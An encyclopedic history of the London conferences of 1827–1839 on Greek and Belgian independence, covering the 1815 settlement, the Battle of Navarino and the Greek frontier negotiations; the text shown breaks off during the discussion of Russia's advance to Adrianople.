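# The London conferences on Greek and Belgian independence, 1827–1839

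## The settlement of 1815 and two revolts that threatened it

The London conferences on Greece and Belgium were two series of meetings at which the great powers of Europe dealt with revolts against the Ottoman sultan and the king of the Netherlands. Britain, France and Russia met on Greece between 1827 and 1832. Austria and Prussia joined them for the meetings on Belgium, which began on 4 November 1830 and led, with long breaks, to the treaties of 1839. Most of the delegates were envoys already posted to London, and they had no permanent staff, charter or budget. Greece became a kingdom in 1832. Belgium became a neutral state in 1839, and the five powers guaranteed its status by treaty.

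Both revolts began as quarrels between a ruler and his subjects. They became European questions because of the peace of 1815.

### What the five powers wanted

The settlement of 1815 consisted of several treaties. In June the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna redrew the map after more than twenty years of war with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. In November, after Napoleon's return and his defeat at Waterloo, the victors imposed an occupation and heavy payments on France, and Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed an alliance to contain it. According to Lascurettes (2017), in *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, these four powers all feared another bid to dominate the continent and another revolution that spread abroad.

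Beyond that, their aims differed. Britain wanted France contained and the coast across the Channel kept out of hostile hands. According to the historian Beatrice de Graaf's *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System*, Prussia wanted to carve up France but had to drop the idea, while Russia and Austria were content with a joint, temporary occupation. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, cared most about keeping monarchs on their thrones, above all in Italy and Germany, where Austria had the most to lose. Tsar Alexander I of Russia spoke of a political system based on law and a firm balance of power, and had more potential strength than any other ruler on the continent. France wanted to be a great power again. In 1818 the four ended the occupation and admitted France as the fifth power. Of the five, France complained most about the treaties.

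The five powers gradually came to defer to one another by region. No treaty required this, but Lascurettes describes an informal division in which Britain watched over the Low Countries, Russia had the leading interest in parts of the Ottoman lands, and Austria dominated northern Italy. Greece and Belgium were thus each in a region where one great power felt entitled to a large say and the others worried about how it would use that influence.

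### The Ottoman Empire and the Greek revolt

The settlement did not cover the Ottoman Empire, although the sultan ruled most of south-eastern Europe, and he had signed none of the treaties. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* (2025) describes how the powers ranked European states and left non-Christian ones outside the system, with no recognised claim on its law. So nobody had guaranteed the sultan's borders, while his government, the Porte, was losing control of the provinces. The Serbs had won a measure of self-rule. Ali Pasha, a governor in what is now north-western Greece, was openly defying the Porte by 1820, and the governor of Egypt had his own army and fleet.

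Russia was the neighbour best placed to gain from Ottoman weakness. It had fought the Ottomans three times since 1768 and taken land each time. It exported grain from its southern provinces through Ottoman straits, and its rulers interpreted a peace treaty of 1774 as giving them the right to speak for the sultan's Orthodox Christian subjects. The other powers feared what Russia would gain if the empire collapsed. Lascurettes credits Russia with repeatedly refraining from exploiting Ottoman decline, at its partners' urging. But Russia fought further wars against the Ottomans in that period, so this restraint has to mean that it took less than it could have.

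The Greek revolt broke out in March 1821. Its older causes included the taxes and inferior legal standing that Ottoman rule imposed on Christians, and the newer one was nationalism. Greek merchants and officers living abroad had absorbed the ideas of the French Revolution, and in 1814 some of them founded a secret society, the Philiki Eteria (Society of Friends), in the Russian port of Odessa. Its members launched the rising while the sultan's troops were fighting Ali Pasha. Their leader, Alexander Ypsilantis, had been an officer in the Russian army, and the tsar disowned him. But when the Ottoman government hanged the Orthodox patriarch in Constantinople that April, it made it hard for Russia to treat the revolt as an internal Ottoman matter. The fighting continued for years, and in 1825 an Egyptian army landed in the Peloponnese to reconquer Greece for the sultan.

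### The Netherlands as a barrier, and the Belgian revolt

Unlike Greece, the Low Countries were an important part of the settlement. In Article 65 of the Final Act, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, the powers joined the old Dutch republic and the former Belgian provinces into one Kingdom of the Netherlands under the House of Orange. Britain was the chief promoter of the union. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* (2025) quotes Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, telling the Belgians that they could be free only if they were strong, and strong only as part of something larger. He wanted a state between France and Prussia that could resist a French army.

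Article 67 also made the new king, William I, Grand Duke of Luxembourg, as compensation for family lands he gave up in Germany. Luxembourg belonged to the German Confederation, the league of German states that the same treaty set up, and its chief town was one of the league's fortresses. Any Belgian claim to Luxembourg would therefore affect Prussia and Austria as well as the Dutch king, a complication that would trouble the conference on Belgium for years.

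The powers also put money into the barrier. Under a British–Dutch agreement printed in Hansard, the record of the British parliament, Britain advanced £2 million for the defences of the Low Countries, and the Dutch sovereign had to match it. In return for this and other payments, Britain kept the Cape of Good Hope and three Dutch settlements in South America. The result was a line of more than twenty fortresses between the North Sea and Mainz on the Rhine, called the Wellington Barrier after the Duke of Wellington, the British general who commanded the occupation of France. De Graaf puts total spending on fortifications in Flanders, Germany, Spain and Italy at 137.5 million francs, which France had to pay.

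The settlement depended on the Belgians being willing to defend the new kingdom. When William put his draft constitution to a body of Belgian notables in 1815, they rejected it by 796 votes to 527, but he brought it into force anyway. The constitution gave two and a half million Dutch the same number of seats in the elected chamber as three and a half million Belgians. It also split the national debt evenly, although the Dutch debt before the union had been twelve times the Belgian debt.

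The Belgians had other complaints. Only one of the seven ministers in 1816 was Belgian, according to *The Kingdom of the Netherlands*, and six of the seven were still northerners in 1830. The ministries never left The Hague, despite a promise that the seat of government would alternate with Brussels. William made Dutch the official language and cut back church schools. The Catholic clergy had objected from the start to his promise of equal protection for every religion, and in a manifesto quoted in *The Question of the Netherlands in 1829-1830* they said it filled them with consternation. Belgian liberals wanted a freer press and disliked the clergy, but they joined the Catholics in a common front in 1828. Both groups also disliked paying for the Dutch colonies, which some of the opposition proposed to sell.

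Most of these grievances were as old as the kingdom, so they cannot explain why the revolt began in August 1830. A hard winter had ruined the harvest. Then, at the end of July, Parisians overthrew King Charles X, and Belgian liberals who were in the city carried the news home. Posters in Brussels promised fireworks for Monday, illuminations for Tuesday and revolution for Wednesday, and rioting began that Wednesday, 25 August. Few people yet wanted a separate state. *The Belgian Revolution, 1830-1842* describes the common hope as self-government under the same crown. William had sent many of his senior commanders and his newest guns to the East Indies, and a force of 8,000 men failed to retake Brussels in late September.

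A Belgian state would leave much of Wellington's line of fortresses in the hands of a new country without the army to man it. Any power that sent troops to defend or seize the line risked meeting another power's troops there, and this risk caused the fear of war in the autumn of 1830.

### A habit of consulting

The alliance of 20 November 1815 gave the powers a means of responding to such crises, though a weak one. Its terms on France were firm. In the text printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, the four allies promised to agree on measures if revolution broke out there again, and to supply troops if the French attacked the occupying army. Article VI was vaguer, providing that the sovereigns or their ministers would meet from time to time to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. An encyclopedia article, *Concert of Europe*, calls this "little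 more than a pious exhortation". The drafting fits that description, since it named no meeting place, set up no office and left open what would happen if the allies disagreed.

After the settlement of 1815, the five powers developed a habit of consulting one another before changing it. Historians call this practice the Concert of Europe, though it had no founding charter. In Lascurettes's view, its central rule was that no power would redraw borders without the others' consent, or at least without talking to them first. Sceptical political scientists reply that the rule was mostly talk and that governments went on doing what suited them. Scholars also disagree about which meetings belong to the Concert. Lascurettes counts twenty-six and leaves out the London conference on Greece, which de Graaf includes. The practice had already come under strain in 1820, when Austria, Prussia and Russia,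 the three conservative monarchies known as the Eastern courts, claimed a general right to put down revolutions by force and Britain refused to accept it.

In 1818 the five powers declared that they would meet to discuss another state's affairs only if that state formally invited them, and that it could take part. William asked them to deliberate on the Belgian revolt in 1830, but the sultan did not invite them to discuss Greece.

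The meetings were either congresses, where rulers or chief ministers dealt with many questions, or conferences, where ambassadors or ministers dealt with one. Ernest Satow, the British diplomat whose 1917 manual became the standard guide to diplomacy, saw "no essential difference" between them (Thorpe 2019). He had a point in law, because an ambassador acting as a plenipotentiary, with written authority to negotiate and sign, could sign a treaty just as a minister could. But the difference mattered a good deal in practice. Rulers and chief ministers had to travel, and after 1822 they nearly stopped meeting. Ambassadors already lived in the host's capital and could meet again the next day or continue for years. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, counts three major congresses in the century, at Vienna in 1814–15, Paris in 1856 and Berlin in 1878, with lesser congresses and conferences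 between them.

The ambassadors' conference was modelled on meetings in occupied Paris, where envoys and ministers of the four allies met every day from July 1815, and once or twice a week from December, until 1818. They kept protocols, the signed records of each sitting. Much of the business was routine (passports, returning soldiers, border towns that would not disarm), but they also supervised French payments, which the allies had set at 1,893 million francs. Smaller states could sit only on subcommittees. De Graaf regards these meetings as the real beginning of collective security in Europe, and she has good evidence that they were serious. But they also had an army of occupation at their disposal, with 1.2 million men at first and 150,000 a year later, commanded by Wellington.

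In a second set of meetings in Paris, from 1817, the same four powers tried the method without a joint force. They met with France to mediate between Spain and Portugal over fighting on the Rio de la Plata in South America. Wellington declined to chair the meetings. The mediation failed, and Spain and Portugal lost their mainland colonies in South America. The London conferences resembled this second body more than the first because they had no joint army, though their members sometimes used their own armies and fleets.

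### What it means to say that the crises were contained

De Graaf writes that the wars after 1815 "remained local". In the same sense, a crisis was contained if no two of the five powers went to war with each other over it. By this narrow definition, a contained crisis could still involve a great deal of killing, even by one of the five, as long as they did not fight each other. It could include the battle of Navarino in 1827, where British, French and Russian ships destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet, Russia's war against the Ottomans in 1828 and 1829, and the two French marches into Belgium.

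Saying that the revolts were contained does not explain who or what contained them. *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire* credits the diplomatic framework of 1815 with keeping the tensions of 1830 from spilling into war, as tensions had after 1789. That may be right, but there would also have been no great-power war if the governments had been too poor, too busy or too frightened to fight.

### Timeline

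The two conferences overlapped. The three powers had declared Greece independent in a protocol of 3 February 1830 (King's Collections, *The London Protocol of 3 February 1830*), but they were still dealing with Greece when the Belgian question arose. According to Fuehr, a partisan author writing during the First World War, Wellington, by then prime minister, suggested that the envoys handling Greece also take on Belgium, joined by colleagues from Austria and Prussia. Some reference works wrongly date the start of the Belgian conference to 20 December 1830. Its first protocol is dated 4 November, and the one signed on 20 December was the seventh.

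| Date | Conference | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 1827 | Greece | Britain, France and Russia agree by treaty to mediate together |
| 20 October 1827 | Greece | Battle of Navarino |
| April 1828 – September 1829 | Greece | Russia fights the Ottoman Empire |
| 3 February 1830 | Greece | The three powers declare Greece independent |
| 4 November 1830 | Belgium | First sitting; the five powers propose an armistice |
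| 20 December 1830 | Belgium | The five powers accept Belgian independence in principle |
| January 1831 | Belgium | Bases of Separation, the first terms for dividing the kingdom: the Dutch king accepts, the Belgians refuse |
| 26 June 1831 | Belgium | Eighteen Articles, the revised terms: the Belgians accept, the Dutch king refuses |
| August 1831 | Belgium | A Dutch army invades Belgium and a French army marches in against it |
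| 15 November 1831 | Belgium | The five powers sign a treaty with Belgium on the basis of new terms, the Twenty-Four Articles |
| 7 May 1832 | Greece | The three powers and Bavaria agree that the Bavarian prince Otto will be king |
| November – December 1832 | Belgium | A French army besieges the Dutch garrison in the citadel of Antwerp |
| 21 May 1833 | Belgium | Open-ended ceasefire |
| 19 April 1839 | Belgium | The Dutch king signs amended terms; the five powers guarantee Belgian neutrality |

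## Greece, 1826–1827: joint mediation that ended in a naval battle

For the first years of the Greek revolt, Britain tried to keep the other great powers, above all Russia, out of it so that the sultan would have time to win. By 1825 this policy was failing. The sultan's own forces had not won, and the Egyptian army that was now winning for him burned villages and enslaved prisoners. This outraged many people in Britain, where a committee of sympathisers had already raised loans for the Greeks. Tsar Alexander died in December 1825, and his brother Nicholas I was readier to use force. Nicholas also had separate quarrels with the sultan over Serbia and the Danubian principalities, in what is now Romania.

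George Canning, the British foreign secretary, doubted that he could stop Russia from acting. But if Britain acted with Russia, it would have some say over how far Russia went. He sent Wellington to St Petersburg to congratulate the new tsar and come to terms on Greece.

### The protocol of 4 April 1826

Wellington signed the protocol for Britain. Nesselrode, the Russian foreign minister, and Lieven, the ambassador in London, signed for the tsar. According to the translation printed in UK Parliament's *Protocol relative to the Affairs of Greece*, the two governments agreed to propose that Greece become a dependency of the Ottoman Empire. The Greeks would pay a fixed yearly tribute and choose their own authorities, though the Porte would have "a certain influence" over the choice. They would have freedom of conscience and trade, and they would buy out the Turkish landowners so that the two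 peoples could live apart. The signatories left the borders to be settled later.

Under Article 3, if the Ottomans refused, Britain and Russia would keep to the same terms "whatever may be the nature of the relations" between the tsar and the Porte, and would press both sides to accept them, "whether in concert or separately". The first phrase allowed for a war between Russia and the Ottomans, and the second gave Britain's advance consent for Russia to pursue the Greek settlement alone. Canning had committed Russia to the aim of a dependent Greece but had not secured a British veto over the means.

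In article 5 both powers promised to seek no increase of territory, no exclusive influence, and no commercial advantage that other nations could not equally obtain. This was the first self-denying clause of the two crises, and the five powers made a similar promise over Belgium in 1831. Article 5 covered gains "in this arrangement", meaning the Greek settlement. It was arguable whether it also covered gains from a Russian war begun over something else, and Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1828.

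It is therefore unclear which government had constrained the other. Russia's Presidential Library, in *Russia and Great Britain signed Petersburg protocol*, calls the document a major diplomatic victory, which seems fair given the wording of article 3. The political scientist Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, places the Greek case at the centre of a dispute over whether the Concert restrained anyone. He cites Korina Kagan, who found so much ordinary power politics in the case that she thought it deprived believers in international institutions of their best example in security affairs. The protocol partly supports her view, since each government signed because it distrusted the other. But Russia had also committed itself to a limited aim, and Britain could hold it to that commitment.

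The protocol gave the Greeks a form of recognition. Greece 2021's *The St. Petersburg Protocol*, published for the bicentenary of the revolt, calls it the first diplomatic document to acknowledge Greece's political existence. It did not improve their military position. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, Ibrahim Pasha, the Egyptian commander and son of Egypt's governor, already held much of the Peloponnese. The fall of Missolonghi that same month also gave the Ottomans the west of central Greece.

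### The treaty of 6 July 1827

France joined the following year. The Greeks had sympathisers there too, and the French government did not want Britain and Russia to settle the affairs of the eastern Mediterranean without it. Canning, by then prime minister, turned the protocol into a treaty. The new foreign secretary, Lord Dudley, signed it in London with the French and Russian ambassadors, Polignac and Lieven.

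In the preamble they cited humanity, but also the damage the war was doing to trade and the piracy it was encouraging. The complaint about piracy was well founded, and much of it concerned the Greeks. Vice-Admiral Sir Edward Codrington, who commanded the British fleet in the Mediterranean, wrote that autumn that Greek ships had almost blockaded Malta and that the Greek provisional government was taking a twentieth of the value of what they seized.

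The main terms followed those of 1826, with some tightening. In the text reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Treaty of London for Greek Independence*, the Greeks would hold their country under the sultan "as under a Lord paramount", an arrangement known as suzerainty, in which they would govern themselves but pay him tribute. The title is misleading, because the three powers were not yet proposing independence. The Porte's vague influence over appointments became "a defined right". The powers repeated the self-denying clause, which now also bound France. They would jointly offer mediation at Constantinople and demand an immediate armistice before any talks began.

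An additional article, which the governments meant to keep secret, set out the means of pressure. If the Porte did not accept mediation within one month, the three powers would open commercial relations with the Greeks and exchange consuls with them, which came close to recognising a government. If either side refused the armistice, the powers would use "all the means which circumstances may suggest to their prudence" to achieve its effects by preventing clashes between the two sides, "without, however, taking any part in the hostilities". They would send conditional instructions to their admirals at once.

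If these measures failed, the powers would "continue to pursue the work of pacification", and they authorised their representatives in London to discuss and decide on any further steps. This provision was the basis of the London conference on Greece. It gave three men already in the city a standing power to decide what to do next, with no staff or rules of procedure, and no limit on their decisions beyond the aims of the treaty. The arrangement was flexible, but the governments had put off the hardest question, which was what they would do if the sultan kept refusing.

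Secrecy ended on 12 July, six days after the signing, when *The Times* printed the treaty. Canning died on 8 August, before the sultan answered, and left the policy to less committed colleagues.

### Why Austria and Prussia stayed out

Britain and Russia had wanted all five powers involved. In article 6 of the 1826 protocol, they agreed to show the text to Austria, France and Prussia and to ask them to join Russia in guaranteeing the eventual settlement. Britain said it could not give such a guarantee itself.

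Metternich refused to join the treaty because he saw the Greeks as rebels against a lawful ruler, and he thought that forcing the sultan to bargain with them would set a precedent for Italians, Poles or Hungarians. Like the other powers, he also feared Russian gains, since Russia was Austria's rival in the Balkans. Prussia had little at stake in the region and followed Austria. The Eastern courts, united against revolution in 1820, were now divided, as the tsar was helping the Greek revolution survive. Austria did not oppose the treaty by force, though in October 1827 Dudley complained about the conduct of neutrals at sea and called the Austrians the worst.

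Their absence made the treaty easier to write, but it also removed the government most likely to have insisted on settling what would follow a refusal.

### What the admirals were supposed to do

The treaty and the first instructions reached Codrington at Smyrna, on the coast of Asia Minor, on the night of 10 August. He was to intercept men, arms and supplies coming to Greece from Turkey or Africa, while taking care that his measures did not "degenerate into hostilities". His daughter, Lady Bourchier, published his letters in *Memoir of the Life of Admiral Sir Edward Codrington*. She was defending him, but readers can check much of the story against the dates and official papers she printed.

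On 11 August Codrington wrote to Stratford Canning, the British ambassador at Constantinople and a cousin of George Canning, that neither he nor his French colleague could see how to stop the Turks by force without committing a hostile act. Canning replied on 19 August that the admirals should come between the two sides and keep the peace with a speaking-trumpet if they could, and with force if they could not. On 1 September he wrote more bluntly that, once all other means had failed, they were to enforce the ban on supplies "by cannon shot". Codrington later quoted those words against the ministers who criticised him.

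By then the Porte had formally refused the armistice, on 29 August, and the Greeks had accepted it a few days later. As a result, the allied fleet restrained only the Ottoman side, though officially it was separating two belligerents.

A large Egyptian fleet left Alexandria early in August and anchored at Navarino, a bay in the south-west Peloponnese, before Codrington could intercept it. His instructions covered supplies on their way to Greece, but not ships already there that might sail from one Ottoman-held Greek port to another. In mid-September he asked London whether he could stop those too, and said that he meant to do so in the meantime.

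In his answer, dated 15 October, Dudley wrote that he wanted to spare the commanders "the possibility of doubt or hesitation". He approved the broader reading, under which they should prevent any movement of Turkish or Egyptian forces by sea. He also thought the fleet's position off the harbour was well suited to this purpose. Codrington received the letter at Malta on 8 November, nineteen days after he had sailed into the harbour and fought a battle there.

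### From a verbal truce to the battle

On 25 September Codrington and the French admiral, Henri de Rigny, met Ibrahim in his tent at Navarino. By their account he gave his word to keep his fleet and army inactive until he had fresh orders from Constantinople and Alexandria, which would take at least twenty days. He also protested that it was unjust to hold him to a truce while the Greeks went on fighting. The admirals replied that the Greeks had accepted mediation and the Turks had not. The two sides signed no written agreement. Codrington told his government he had understood that signing one was not the Ottoman custom.

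Within days the two sides disagreed about what it meant. The Greeks, several of whose commanders were British volunteers, attacked in the Gulf of Corinth, and in early October Ibrahim twice sent ships to relieve the town of Patras. Codrington had only one ship of the line and a few smaller vessels, but he fired on the Ottoman ships and turned them back. When the news reached London, Dudley, the foreign secretary, wrote privately that he was gratified by Codrington's "spirit and ability".

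Ibrahim's army then devastated the countryside. A British captain reported families living in caves and eating boiled grass. Count Heiden had now arrived with a Russian squadron, and on 17 October he and the other two admirals wrote to Ibrahim to demand an explanation. Ibrahim's interpreter swore that nobody knew where Ibrahim was, and the letter came back unopened.

The next day they set out three options in a joint protocol, which The Gazette later published. They could blockade Navarino through the winter, but storms might scatter their ships. They could anchor inside the bay and keep the Ottoman fleet idle, but that would settle nothing. Or they could take up a position in the bay and put their proposals to Ibrahim again. They chose the third, believing that "the imposing presence of the squadrons" would produce a decision without bloodshed. No government had ordered them into the bay.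 According to notes Codrington dictated eleven years later, he had already made up his mind and steered de Rigny into proposing the plan.

Codrington seems to have sincerely expected no fight, since he told his wife so in a letter on the evening of 19 October. But his written orders that day also prepared for one. No ship was to fire first, but if any Turkish ship fired, the allies were to destroy it. He also reminded his captains of Nelson's maxim that no captain could do very wrong by laying his ship alongside an enemy's.

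Codrington was nearly as worried about his allies as about the Ottomans. He remarked that the French and Russians would as soon fight each other as the Ottomans, and he put the British ships between them. He stationed the French opposite the Egyptian ships to give the French officers serving there as instructors a strong reason to leave, and all but the senior one did.

The fleet sailed in at about two in the afternoon of 20 October 1827. The Ottoman and Egyptian ships lay in a crescent, with their broadsides towards the centre and fireships near the entrance. In his official despatch, Codrington reported that the frigate *Dartmouth* sent a boat to one of the fireships, whose crew shot a lieutenant and several of his men. The *Dartmouth* and the French flagship answered with muskets, an Egyptian ship fired a cannon at the French flagship, and the fighting spread through both fleets. This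 is the victors' account, but Bourchier also printed a report that an Ottoman officer had come aboard as the British flagship entered and asked Codrington not to bring in so large a force while Ibrahim was away. An Ottoman captain who saw a foreign fleet ignore that request, and then saw armed men rowing towards his fireships, had some reason to think the attack had begun.

| | Britain, France and Russia | Ottomans and Egyptians |
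|---|---|---|
| Ships of the line | 10 | 3 |
| Frigates | 10 | 17 |
| Smaller warships | 7 | about 63 |
| Fireships | none | 5 or 6 |
| Guns | 1,252 | 2,158 |
| Killed and wounded | 181 killed, 480 wounded | about 4,000 killed or wounded |
| Ships lost | none | about 55 |

The Ottoman figures are uncertain. Codrington counted 89 vessels, while a statement in The Gazette by the secretary of one of the Ottoman admirals listed about 65. On either count, the allies had fewer ships but far more large ones, and over half the Ottoman guns were on corvettes and brigs, which were too weak to fight a ship of the line. The same secretary said that 650 of the 850 men on his admiral's ship died, more than three times the number of allied dead in the whole battle.

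### A failure of control

The three governments were still officially at peace with the sultan, and their representatives tried to maintain that position. The day after the battle, the admirals told the Ottoman commanders that they had come without hostile intent and were ready to resume good relations, but would destroy whatever was left if anyone fired again. On 30 October, the embassies' interpreters in Constantinople asked the Ottoman foreign minister whether he considered the two sides at war. He answered that the Porte would refuse foreign interference until the Day of Judgment.

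The British government made Codrington a Knight Grand Cross of the Order of the Bath on 13 November, and four days later sent him ten questions about why he had fought. It asked, among other things, whether anyone had written down the truce, whether he had told the Ottoman commander why he was coming in, and why he had not chosen the second of the three options. In January 1828 the King's Speech to Parliament referred to the battle as an "untoward event".

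The government recalled Codrington that summer. *Edward Codrington (1770-1851)*, by Walking with the Philhellenes, links the recall to the charge that he had exceeded his instructions at Navarino, and to fears in London that the battle had helped Russia. The official charges, which Bourchier reproduces with Codrington's replies, were mostly about events after the battle, namely how he had understood his blockade orders and why he had not stopped Egyptian ships from carrying Greek captives to Egypt. In those replies, too, he complained that ministers had not told him clearly what they wanted.

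Codrington's temperament contributed to the battle. He disliked diplomacy and sympathised with the Greeks, and a more cautious admiral might have stayed outside the bay. But the governments were more at fault. They had agreed to put pressure on the sultan without agreeing on what to do if he resisted, so the decision passed to the officers on the spot. The three representatives in London had the power to decide on further measures, but news from Navarino took about three weeks to reach them and orders took as long to go back. Even a conference that met every day could have controlled the fleet only by settling beforehand how much force the admirals might use, and after what warning.

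The vagueness may also have been necessary to reach a treaty at all. Britain wanted to avoid a war with the Ottomans, and Russia was prepared for one. If the negotiators had tried to specify what would follow a refusal, they might well have failed to agree, and Russia could then have acted alone. The ambiguous wording kept the three powers together long enough to send a fleet.

There is a good case that Greece gained from this loss of control. In 1827 the Greeks had fewer than 5,000 regular troops, against some 25,000 Ottomans in central Greece and 15,000 Egyptians in the Peloponnese, and their government was close to bankrupt. As Codrington argued in his defence, even a successful winter blockade would have left Ibrahim's army free to go on destroying the country by land. The battle wrecked the fleet that supplied and transported that army. Without the battle, there might have been nothing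 left for the diplomats to settle. Ioannis Capodistrias, who became the Greek head of state in January 1828, wrote to Codrington later that year that his service to Greece had begun with that "mémorable journée".

That defence is strong, but it justifies the battle by Greek independence, which none of the three governments had asked for. Their treaty provided for a province under the sultan, and the battle did not secure even that. Ibrahim's army was still in the Peloponnese, the sultan still refused to negotiate, and Russia could still press for the settlement separately, as Britain had agreed in the protocol of 1826.

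## Greece, 1828–1832: drawing a state while one member was at war

On 26 April 1828 Russia, one of the three powers that had offered to mediate between the sultan and the Greeks, declared war on the Ottoman Empire. Britain and France could have ended the London conference then, but they kept it going for another four years.

The tsar's official grounds for war had little to do with Greece. In the Akkerman Convention of 1826, the sultan had promised Russia free passage for merchant ships through the Straits and self-government for Serbia and the Danubian principalities. After Navarino, he repudiated the convention and called for a holy war. In *Independent Greece*, the geographer Wagstaff attributes the Russian declaration to the sultan's failure to withdraw his troops from the principalities. The Presidential Library's *The Treaty of Adrianople was signed 190 years ago* gives the Greek revolt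 and the treaty of 1827 as the immediate reason. The grounds mattered legally because the 1827 promises to stay out of the fighting and seek no territory applied only to Greece, so a war over Akkerman formally broke neither.

Britain and France stayed because they expected Russia to win. Wagstaff writes that they thought a Russian victory might put the Greeks under the tsar's protection, and walking out would have made that more likely. Nicholas made staying easier by giving up his belligerent rights in the Mediterranean, where his squadron was serving alongside theirs. Later in 1828 he took some of those rights back and blockaded the Dardanelles, which the British government resented but tolerated. Russia's admiral dropped out of joint operations. The three powers did not record that peace allowed him to rejoin the operations until February 1830, in a protocol printed in full in SigmaLive's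 *London Protocol* (2026).

The conference resumed at the Foreign Office on 2 July 1828, with Lord Aberdeen, Wellington's new foreign secretary, in the chair. Over the next four years its members kept changing their minds about how large Greece should be and whether it should be independent.

| Date | Territory | Status | Why the terms changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1828 | The Peloponnese, nearby islands and the Cyclades | Under the three powers' provisional protection | The powers wanted to keep Ottoman troops from returning |
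| 22 March 1829 | The mainland up to a line from the Gulf of Arta to the Gulf of Volos, with Euboea and the Cyclades | Self-governing but tributary to the sultan | The ambassadors at Poros recommended a wider frontier |
| 3 February 1830 | The mainland up to a shorter line between the rivers Aspropotamos and Spercheios, with Euboea, Skyros and the Cyclades | Independent | Britain feared Russian influence over a tributary state, and the Porte wanted a smaller one |
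| 26 September 1831 | The Arta–Volos line again, if the Porte would agree | Independent | Surveyors could not mark out the line of 1830, and Britain had a new government |
| 7 May 1832 | Left to talks in Constantinople | Independent kingdom under Otto of Bavaria | Greece had no ruler |
| 21 July and 30 August 1832 | The Arta–Volos line, including the district of Lamia | Independent kingdom | The Porte accepted money and wanted help against Egypt |

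### A French army in the Morea

Ibrahim's army was still in the Peloponnese (then known as the Morea). On 19 July 1828 the conference agreed that France should send troops on behalf of all three powers to remove it. General Maison landed at the end of August with about 14,000 men. By then Codrington, in one of his last acts as commander, had gone to Alexandria and persuaded Ibrahim's father, Mehmet Ali, to bring the army home. The Egyptians sailed in September and October without fighting the French. Most of the Ottoman garrisons gave up their fortresses almost without resistance, but the French besieged the castle at the mouth of the Gulf of Corinth for some days. Fever killed many more of Maison's men than the fighting did.

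The governments managed this much better than the naval campaign of 1827. They decided in advance who would use force and for what purpose, and they chose a force strong enough that hardly anyone resisted it. Codrington's bargain and the Russian war, which kept the sultan's main armies on the Danube, also helped a great deal.

French troops were slow to leave Greece. The convention of May 1832, printed in PA Hellenic Foundation's *Prometheus Resurrected*, still had to provide for "the troops of the Alliance hitherto stationed in Greece", who would go home once a Bavarian corps replaced them. The three powers had tolerated the French army there, but in the protocol of February 1830 they agreed that none of them would send troops into Greece without the consent of the other two.

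### The ambassadors at Poros

In July 1828 the conference also asked for advice on the frontier. The three powers' ambassadors to the Porte had left Constantinople after Navarino, so their governments sent them to Greece to find out what the country needed. Their instructions suggested that the new state should contain a fair share of the people who had rebelled and have a clear frontier that was easy to defend. The instructions then listed four possible lines, the northernmost starting at the Gulf of Volos and the southernmost cutting Greece off near the Isthmus of Corinth.

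The men in London did not know the region well. They told the ambassadors, wrongly according to Wagstaff, that Euboea, the large island along the east coast, was almost entirely Turkish and had taken no part in the revolt.

Stratford Canning, Guilleminot of France and Ribeaupierre of Russia met on the island of Poros from September to December 1828 and discussed the settlement with Greek representatives. Guilleminot, a soldier and geographer, strongly influenced the result. The three envoys recommended a frontier from the Gulf of Arta in the west to the Gulf of Volos in the east, following mountains and passes that a small army could hold. They also wanted to include three islands whose inclusion was in doubt: Samos, because it had been free of Ottoman rule for about eight years; Crete, because most of its people were Greek and the sultan could use it as a base to attack Greece; and Euboea,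 because it lay so close to the proposed frontier.

Their report was the best evidence the conference had. In June 1830 Lord Holland asked in the House of Lords whether the government had specially sent anyone to attend the boundary discussions. According to Hansard, Aberdeen answered that it had not and referred him to the papers from Poros.

On 16 November 1828, while the ambassadors were still working on their report, the conference took the Morea, the neighbouring islands and the Cyclades under provisional protection. Many accounts, including the PA Hellenic Foundation's, describe this as the creation of a self-governing Greece of that size. Wagstaff, working from the state papers, mentions only the protection. His version fits the dates better, since the ambassadors did not report until 12 December. The protocol was in effect a warning to the sultan not to send an army back once the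 French left. But Wellington, now prime minister, wanted Greece to consist of little more than the Morea, and Capodistrias had good reason to fear that the provisional line would become permanent.

France and Russia favoured the wider frontier, and on 22 March 1829 Aberdeen, Polignac and Lieven adopted the Arta–Volos line. They included Euboea but left out Crete and Samos. Greece would have a hereditary Christian prince under Ottoman suzerainty and pay the sultan 1.5 million piastres a year. Samos went back to the sultan under a special status, and in 1830 he gave Crete to Mehmet Ali as a reward for helping him against the Greeks.

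The British government regarded these terms as an opening offer to the Porte, and Stratford Canning resigned because it showed little enthusiasm for his work. The Porte did not take even the offer seriously. When the ambassadors presented the terms on 9 July 1829, the sultan replied with a decree pardoning his subjects in the Morea, on condition that they gave up the fortresses and returned Muslim property. On 15 August he accepted the London terms, but only for the Morea and the Cyclades. Two years of joint diplomacy, a naval battle and a French expedition had brought him to this partial acceptance, and the Russian army forced him to accept the rest within a month.

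### Why Russia stopped at Adrianople

Russia's first campaign, in 1828, had failed. In June 1829 General Diebitsch beat the main Ottoman army at Kulevcha and crossed the Balkan mountains. By the time he took Adrianople in August, the road to Constantinople was open. The Hellenic Army's *The Treaty of Adrianople (2 September 1829)* says the Russians came within 60 kilometres of the city. According to *Russia's New Policy in the near East after the Peace of Adrianople* (1937), the survival of the Ottoman Empire in Europe "suddenly became the issue in St Petersburg".

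In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, the political scientist Rendall (2006) draws on the Russians' own correspondence to dispute some historians' view that Russia held back because it feared British and French retaliation. The British and French ambassadors at Constantinople were preparing to call up their fleets, but their governments did not want a confrontation. The French government even proposed partitioning the Ottoman Empire with Russia. The Russian ministers in London reported that their country's victories had surprised Wellington and that Aberdeen grew friendlier with each one. Nesselrode told Diebitsch that the Western ambassadors could now do "very little harm". Nicholas believed that the British government no longer feared seeing Russia as master of Constantinople, and concluded that Russia should be "more modest, more generous and more consistent than ever".

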